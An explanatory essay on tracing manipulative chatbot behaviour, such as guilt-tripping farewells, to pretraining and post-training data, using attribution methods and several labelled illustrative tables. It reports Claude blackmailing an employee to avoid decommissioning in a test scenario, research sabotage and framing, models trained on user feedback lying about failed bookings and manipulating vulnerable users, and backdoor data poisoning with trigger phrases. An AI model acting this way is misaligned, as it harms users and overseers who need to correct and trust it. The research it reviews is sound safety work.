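The researcher first needs a rule for which passages count as reproachful farewells, and has to apply it to the entire training text, because removing only the 200 top-ranked passages might leave thousands of similar ones that have the same effect. The researcher then replaces the matching passages with other text so that every model trains on the same number of tokens.

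Any change to the training data changes a model a little, so a second model should be trained without an equally large random group of passages. A third could be trained without affectionate farewells. If that lowers the probability of the guilt trip as much as removing the reproaches does, the guilt trip depended on farewell scenes in general rather than on the reproaches.

Each version also needs several random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. In these invented results, the measurement is the log-probability of the guilt trip minus that of its control reply, averaged over the thirty farewells.

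| Removed from the training text | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −1.9 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Random passages | −2.2 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Reproachful farewells | −2.9 | −2.6 | −2.9 | −2.8 |

Removing the reproachful farewells lowers the measurement by 0.7 more than removing random passages does, which makes the guilt trip about half as likely as in the control. Changing only the random seed moves the measurement by up to 0.3, so a single run of each version could not have established a difference of 0.7.

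This result would not directly confirm the influence scores, because they estimate the effect of reweighting a document, whereas the test replaces the removed text with other text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that an estimate for one kind of change (removing, reweighting or replacing text) doesn't justify a claim about the other two. They also regard unlearning, the less compute-intensive check in the study of social reasoning, as only a way to screen candidates, since a model can recover what it has unlearned.

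### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining can also test an attribution method as a whole. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data and predicts each subset's effect on the reply by adding up the method's scores for the documents in that subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

For example, suppose a method gives the memoir a score of +0.4 for the goodnight reply, an archive of text messages +0.1, an advice page −0.2 and a soup recipe 0. Training on four subsets gives these invented results:

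| Subset | Predicted effect | Actual log-probability | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memoir and text messages | +0.5 | −14.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Memoir and advice page | +0.2 | −15.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Text messages and recipe | +0.1 | −15.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advice page and recipe | −0.2 | −15.9 | 4 | 4 |

With n subsets and no ties, Spearman's correlation is

LDS = 1 − 6 × Σ (difference in rank)² / (n × (n² − 1))

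The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering of four subsets scores at least 0.8 one time in six. Real tests use many more subsets and average the score over many replies.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reported such scores for language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. Its attribution method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on for each of many overlapping subsets of documents. Each add-on shifts the model's predictions as further training on its subset would. The method applies every add-on and records how the loss on the reply under study changes. It then looks for document scores that would explain all these changes, preferring solutions in which most scores are zero.

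The table gives the average LDS over 500 queries, using 256 subsets for each model. GTE is an embedding search, and AirRep trains an encoder specifically for attribution.

| Method | 286 million | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
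| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE did best at every size. LoGra, the only gradient method in this comparison, was only slightly better than keyword matching. But even a correlation of 0.167 means the predicted ranks account for about 3% of the variation in the actual ranks.

Random variation between training runs may explain part of this. If random seeds change a reply more than the choice of subset does, even perfect scores would correlate weakly with the results. MAGIC, which holds the starting point and data order fixed, reached a correlation of 0.97 in its test on instruction data.

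An LDS this low is weak evidence about any single document. Each subset contains a huge number of documents, so a method could get a positive score by being roughly right about broad kinds of text and wrong about every individual memoir. Dagli and colleagues also trained the models briefly on the 10, 20 or 50 top-ranked examples and compared the effect with that of training on random examples. The difference in log-probability was never larger than 0.0125, and in two of the twelve comparisons it had the wrong sign. Differences this small suggest that the top-ranked examples affected the reply hardly more than random ones, although the paper describes the results as robust.

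One of their examples resembles the shutdown plea. They gave OLMo-2-7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model continued defiantly. STRIDE traced this to legal advice for federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. That page may have contributed, but the ranking alone is weak evidence that it did.

STRIDE tends to give documents a score of zero, which can also be a problem when tracing guilt trips. In the pretraining tests, it typically gave only 53 to 56 documents a score above zero. If the model had learned to make people feel guilty from ten thousand novels, a list this short would leave out nearly all of them.

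### When removing one document changes nothing

When many documents teach a model the same thing, the model can learn it without any one of them. Suppose a model's tendency to guilt-trip starts at 0, and each scene of a reproachful farewell closes half of the remaining gap to the full tendency, 1. After n scenes, the tendency is 1 − ½ⁿ.

| Scenes in the training text | Tendency | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing all |
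| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With ten scenes, the reductions from removing each scene alone add up to 0.01, but removing all ten together would eliminate almost the entire tendency. This is one reason Matlin and colleagues warn that the sum of document scores doesn't equal a group's effect.

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how quickly individual training images lose importance in image generators. Their generators consisted of many components, each trained on part of the images. To remove a training image's influence, they switched off every component trained on it and generated the output again from the same random noise. They repeated this for each training image and recorded the largest change from any single removal.

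They trained 24 of these generators on 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change shrank as the number of training images grew, approximately following a power law. The same happened when they removed all photographs of one person or all works by one artist.

Dai and Gifford tested two other explanations for why removing data had less effect in larger datasets. The first was that the result was an artefact of switching off components, so they trained 1,282 ordinary models of handwritten digits, nearly all of them with one image left out. The largest change was again smaller for models trained on 1,024 images than for those trained on 256. The second was that the removed data made up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so they divided a dataset into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time. The effect of a removal still fell as the dataset grew.

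In the WebWire press release *When AI art has no author*, Dai argues that if no single removal changes an image, it makes little sense to attribute the image to any one piece of data. That is reasonable, but a larger group could still be the source, because nobody removed every portrait or every handwritten 7. Removing one portrait painter leaves the others, and the 96 random groups probably all contained similar digits. Generated images were also rarely completely independent of single training images in the one test that could detect it. In that test, which used only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed exactly the same whichever training image was missing.

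The experiments used images, and language models may lose their dependence on single documents at a different rate. But they should still lose it for material such as guilt trips in ordinary English.

### When 250 documents are enough

A small group of documents can still have a large effect if it teaches something that the rest of the corpus doesn't. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

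Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each configuration. To create a backdoor, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training text. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that text.

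Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had processed, and much less on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

These results are consistent with the redundancy argument. Removing one of the 250 documents would probably change little, but removing 150 would leave 100, which were too few. The group is necessary even though no single document is. It can also be tiny, probably because nothing else in the corpus teaches the model what should follow the trigger. In the influence calculation, this means that changing the model's response to the trigger barely affects the loss on the rest of the text.

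Everyday guilt-tripping looks much more like the image generator case. "Goodnight" is a common cue that already has many likely replies, and a model can learn the reproachful one from sources ranging from novels to forum quarrels. A few hundred extra guilt trips in the training data would have to compete with all the other text about saying goodnight.

A guilt trip tied to a rare cue would be the exception. Suppose the training text includes 300 transcripts from one companion app, and the model reproaches users only when the prompt gives it the name of that app's character. A small, identifiable source is then plausible. Replacing the name with an invented one and sampling the farewells again would be an easy first check.

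### IF-Guide: suppressing toxic text during training

The closest published attempt to trace a harmful style to its source and suppress it there concerns toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues first tried the standard approach. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each training example by its average influence on a varied set of toxic completions. Then they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

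Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model also became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the ranking. High-scoring documents often contained many common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, that help with any completion. A document can also contain thousands of tokens, only a few of them toxic, so a single score may miss a short insult or flag a page of harmless text around it.

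#### From documents to tokens

Their method, IF-Guide, uses the influence contrast, with a set of non-toxic completions as the control, and splits it so that every token has its own score. Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens didn't work well, so Coalson and colleagues added a selection procedure:

1. Mark every token whose score is in the top 1%.
2. Rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores. This puts documents with isolated high scores, which are often spurious, near the bottom.
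3. Go down the list and select the marked tokens, along with the token on either side of each.
4. Stop at 2% of the training text.

#### The penalty

IF-Guide leaves the selected tokens in the text but reverses their part of the training loss:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ × Σ log p(selected tokens)

With λ = 1, a selected token that the model gives a probability of 0.05 contributes log 0.05, or −3.0, to the loss. If the probability falls to 0.01, the contribution falls to −4.6. Training lowers the loss, so it now makes the model less likely to produce that token in that context.

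Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions for each test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion from a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Removing examples with banned words | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
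| Removing examples a classifier rates as toxic | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| Steering replies with a reward model (RAD) | 13.8% | 27.8% | Not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced explicit toxicity by a factor of about 9 and implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, by a factor of 2.4. The implicit toxicity result is more relevant to guilt trips, which rarely contain offensive words. It is also a more independent test, because the same classifier was used to measure explicit toxicity and to select the toxic completions for the trace.

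This raised perplexity by 19%. Fine-tuning a finished model with the penalty worked about as well and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. The scores also carried over between models, so a 160-million-parameter model could select the tokens for a larger one.

The penalty's success doesn't prove that the selected tokens were the source of the toxicity. Training a model to avoid insults in 2% of its text should make it less likely to produce insults, wherever it learned them. A better test would apply the same penalty to an equal number of toxic tokens with low influence scores. Matlin and colleagues suggest that a classifier needing less computation might choose the tokens just as well, once the computation for IF-Guide's influence scores is taken into account. They also note that the tests reused the same web text, so it is unclear whether the findings would hold for another corpus.

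For the goodnight reply, the penalty would apply to reproachful lines in novels as well as on unsubscribe pages. The model might then become worse at writing or recognising a manipulative character, so the evaluation should include fiction.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

The trace of the shutdown plea suggested that stories about machines with a will to live had influenced the model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broader version of this idea by changing what models read about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, in four versions:

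- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever it says about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without most discussion of AI or stories about evil machines, such as Hal. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and repeated documents from the rest took its place.
- **More misaligned AI:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or seeking power.
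- **More aligned AI:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces similar temptations and acts well.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Tice and colleagues then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often the models chose the misaligned one. They had generated synthetic documents for the scenarios based on articles, but not for those based on textbooks.

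| Version | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| More misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| More aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would score 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% had little preference either way. The stories about misaligned AI had only a small effect, which disappeared on the textbook scenarios. The stories about aligned AI produced a strong preference for aligned choices, even in scenarios they hadn't covered.

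The comparison between the two synthetic sets is the best controlled, because both describe AIs in similar situations and make up the same share of the text. The filtered model is more informative about natural sources, but there is no control model trained with a random 9.3% of the text removed. Each version had only one seed, since a single run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on more text about aligned AI. The model trained on more text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A researcher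 who tested only the finished assistants might have concluded that adding text about misaligned AI made the model safer.

Adding aligned stories only at the very end of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, gave a similar result after post-training (15.2%) to adding them throughout (13.2%).

Choosing between two written options is very different from guilt-tripping a user, and Tice and colleagues don't claim that their models would carry out the actions they chose. But their design could be used to test the goodnight reply. One version of the training data could include stories in which companion chatbots cling to departing users, and another could include stories in which they say goodnight kindly. This would show whether such text can teach a model to guilt-trip users, as the small experiment on state media did for political answers. To find out whether text already in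 the corpus taught it, the researcher would also need one version with the naturally occurring reproachful farewells removed and another with random passages removed. At the speed of Tice and colleagues' runs, training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 105 GPU-hours, so training on these four versions and an unchanged one, with three seeds each, would take about 1,600 GPU-hours.

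## Deciding whether pretraining or later training was the source

The goodnight reply ("Fine, leave. Everyone does in the end.") comes from a finished assistant, and pretraining is only the first stage of making one. The developers may have trained the model to imitate a clingy written farewell. In preference tuning, a rater may have picked the clingier of two farewells because it sounded warmer. If users who feel guilty give more thumbs-up, reinforcement learning can reward guilt trips that nobody wrote. Developers also train models on another model's answers, which can pass on that model's habits. In all these cases, a list of pretraining documents could leave out the main source.

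### Comparing the model at each stage

The basic test is to give the same thirty goodnights to the base model and to the checkpoint from each later stage. At each stage, the researcher computes the log-probability of the guilt trip minus that of its control, then samples about 1,000 replies and counts the guilt trips. These invented rates show some of the patterns that could appear:

| Base model | After imitation | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Likeliest explanation |
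| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% | Pretraining supplied the habit and later training failed to remove it |
| 0.1% | 6% | 6% | 5% | The written answers encouraged it |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 7% | 6% | The preference pairs encouraged it |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% | The reward encouraged it |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4% | Imitation suppressed a pretraining habit and reinforcement learning brought it back |

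The log-probability can reveal changes that sampling misses. If the measurement rises from −9 to −6, the guilt trip has become 20 times as likely relative to the control, but 1,000 samples may contain no guilt trips at either stage. Finding none in 1,000 shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

The base model needs the conversation formatted as a transcript, and its answer will depend on how the transcript begins. The heading "Chat with a lonely companion bot" encourages more reproaches than "Customer service log". It therefore helps to try several headings, and to give the later checkpoints the plain transcript as well as their usual chat format. The comparison should also include a checkpoint from before mid-training, because mid-training data can include assistant dialogue.

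Outsiders can also compare different assistants built on the same base model. If two teams used different post-training data and both assistants guilt-trip users, the shared base model is the more likely source.

### Anthropic's account of blackmail

The best-known claim that pretraining taught a model to threaten people concerns Anthropic's Claude. In a fictional test scenario, Claude is an agent with access to a company's emails. It learns that Kyle, an employee, is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the decommissioning. According to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of trials.

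In a technical post of the same name, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless encouraged blackmail by accident.
2. Training for other abilities had blackmail as a side effect.
3. Safety training had gaps, so the model fell back on its "pretraining prior", meaning what the base model expects an AI to do in such a story.

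They now think the third is "largely responsible". Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and a job to do.

#### The evidence for pretraining

Anthropic ran a small version of its post-training, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so this training did not seem to cause the problem.

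Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly linked good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the model relied on other expectations when it played a different character.

Finally, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of synthetic fiction about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chat data. It misbehaved substantially less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not written to match the tests. This improvement and those from other new data lasted through reinforcement learning. A baseline model without the new data also improved during reinforcement learning, which they consider evidence against the first two explanations.

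However, that reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful. Its results are therefore little evidence about whether training on coding or other agentic work encouraged blackmail, so the second explanation remains less well tested than the first.

#### What the new training data changed

The researchers then tried several kinds of chat data on Sonnet 4. The table shows average misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

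| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which the AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the latter kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test.

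Training on the advice and training on the stories both helped reduce the blackmail, but that doesn't prove where the behaviour came from. New data can override a behaviour whichever stage of training the model learned it in. The advice is post-training data and the stories resemble pretraining text, so if a successful fix revealed a behaviour's origin, these two would point to different stages.

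The claim that the blackmail came from fiction about AI is also narrower than the claim that it came from pretraining. A base model could learn to make threats from crime novels or news reports about human blackmailers. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but their experiments added good stories and didn't remove bad ones. Two other results make the explanation more plausible, though neither tested Claude's blackmail. Hal ranked first in the trace of the shutdown plea, and filtering discussion of AI out of the pretraining data reduced misaligned choices in a separate experiment.

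Anthropic's announcement on X kept some of this uncertainty by introducing its explanation with "We believe". It named the original source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes the next sentence, in which the company says its post-training wasn't making the behaviour worse or better. Leistner's Euronews headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, instead presents the company's belief as a finding. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do", as if someone had traced the threats to particular stories.

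### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a behaviour that appeared during preference tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model almost always refused harmful requests. After preference tuning, it complied 7.63% of the time when the request included a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but still refused nearly all the same requests without the instruction.

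The preference data consisted of 378,341 pairs of replies from 20 language models. GPT-4o had graded the replies, and each pair matched the highest-scoring reply with a randomly chosen alternative. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used the model from before preference tuning:

1. They took 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and, for each one, subtracted the average activations for a harmless reply from those for a harmful reply. The average of these differences is the probe.
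2. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the accepted one.
3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between these differences and the probe.

They then removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the preference tuning. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests that included a harmless instruction.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
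| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The probe did best when the most pairs were removed. It also cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. But the random removals differ by 1.5 points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

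Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the accepted reply complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. Swapping the two replies in 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced compliance to 1.7%. Swapping them in 30,000 random pairs also reduced it, to 5.0%, so part of the improvement didn't depend on the ranking.

This method would suit the goodnight reply well if guilt trips first appeared during preference tuning, because the rejected reply in each training pair answers the same prompt as the accepted one and so serves as a control.

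### Representation gradients

Li, Zhao and colleagues, who found influence functions unreliable on harmful examples in 2024, introduced RepT in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). RepT also works with activations. For each example, it combines the activations at the last token of the prompt with a gradient at the first token of the reply. This gradient gives the change in the activations, rather than in the parameters, that would most increase the loss. RepT ranks training examples by how closely their combined lists of numbers match that of the reply under study.

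Researchers planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the mixture. On average, 99.6% of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest for a harmful reply were planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for ordinary influence functions. In another test, 250 planted prompts each began with the trigger "TY", and the figures were 99.9%, 8.5% and 5.3%, respectively. In a speed comparison, RepT took 0.37 hours and influence functions took 20 hours.

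These results are impressive, but planted examples are easier to recognise than a naturally occurring source. In DATE-LM, activation similarity also did very well on ordinary conversations, but much worse when the researchers added safe lookalikes. RepT needs a similar test, using kind farewells that share the gloomy tone of the guilt trips.

Its focus on the start of a reply could also be a problem. At the last layer, the gradient at the first token depends only on the prediction of the second token. If a chatbot writes three friendly sentences before its guilt trip, this gradient would carry no information about the guilt trip.

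### When later training brings out an older habit

Reddy and colleagues looked for training examples that weaken a model's safety training without being harmful themselves. They compared the gradients of the examples in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset, with those of 43,469 unsafe replies. They removed the 20% of examples that matched best and trained three small models on the rest, with three seeds for each. The table shows how often an attack that appends an optimised string of characters got each model to comply with harmful requests.

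| Model | All data | Filtered by a judge model | Filtered by gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The largest fall is 22% in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. The removed data included disproportionately many Python errors and arithmetic problems told as stories, but Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the harm. They also didn't test specific behaviours such as sycophancy. Still, if guilt-tripping returns late in training, data that contains no guilt-tripping may have weakened whatever was suppressing a habit learned in pretraining.

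Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied this relation between old and new training in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The training strengthened internal features associated with manipulation, deception and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening a single feature in models trained on harmless advice could also produce misaligned answers, in one case 62% of the time.

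Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's data to see what kind of text these features respond to. The top documents included descriptions of villains and accounts of domination and abuse. But fine-tuning on these human-written documents, even when they were arranged as questions and answers, never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached 4.6% was incoherent 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, and one model fine-tuned on them gave 10.4% misaligned answers while remaining mostly coherent. The same model gave 4.0% when fine-tuned on pairs inspired by random documents.

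The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the question-and-answer style or something about machine-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant rather than create a new one. They can't show that the villain documents formed the persona, because they ranked documents by how strongly each one activates a feature, and they don't know what the four models were trained on. If their suggestion is right, a sudden rise in guilt trips after imitation training shows that this stage made the assistant use them, but the model may have learned how to guilt-trip people much earlier.

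### Learning manipulation from users' approval

If a model learned manipulation through reinforcement learning, there may be no written example of it to find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users and then learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

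Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had received safety training. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. The simulated feedback was not representative of real users, but the 2% result means that training could reward manipulation even if few people respond this way. Vetter and colleagues cite later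 studies in which reinforcement learning with flawed rewards, or even rewards that seemed harmless, caused broad misalignment.

To trace manipulative behaviour, a researcher needs the conversations and ratings from later training. Williams and colleagues used a method that found new behaviour only through random sampling, so the ratings could only strengthen replies the model already produced occasionally. Pretraining may have made guilt trips possible before users' approval made them common. The comparison of training stages should also include goodnight messages from users who seem lonely or dependent, because an average over all users could hide guilt trips aimed at a few.

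### Traits without a visible source

Developers often train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can pass on a trait that no training document displays. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, researchers used a prompt or fine-tuning to give a teacher a trait, such as a love of a particular animal. The teacher then wrote number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning, and the researchers filtered out any explicit reference to the trait. A student that began as a copy of the original model still acquired the trait when trained on the remaining text.

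Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying those associated with a trait. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references. The researchers acknowledge that this is possible but say the effect occurred without such references. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* adds that the effect is fragile, which could tempt researchers to report only the traits that transferred.

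*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers a possible explanation for how a student model could learn a preference for owls from a teacher model's list of numbers, which never mentions owls. In two open models, the teacher's prompt had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its activations, and the student learned a similar vector from the teacher's text.

The same thing might happen with a trait closer to guilt-tripping. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes training student models on replies from Gemma 3 27B, which expresses negative emotion unusually often. If a chatbot learned its reproachful farewells from filtered text of this kind, people reading the top-ranked documents would label nearly all of them "none of these", even if the influence scores were correct.

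A better approach is to group the training text by the model that wrote it. Xiao and Aranguri did this with OLMo 2's preference data, although the harmful replies in that data were visible. When they removed all the pairs from the four models most overrepresented near the top of the probe's ranking, compliance fell from 7.63% to 2.33%. For a hidden trait, the researcher could also train a student from a different base model on the same text. Hidden transfer works best when teacher and student share a base model. If only the student with the teacher's base model starts guilt-tripping users, the trait probably didn't come from anything a reader could find in the text.
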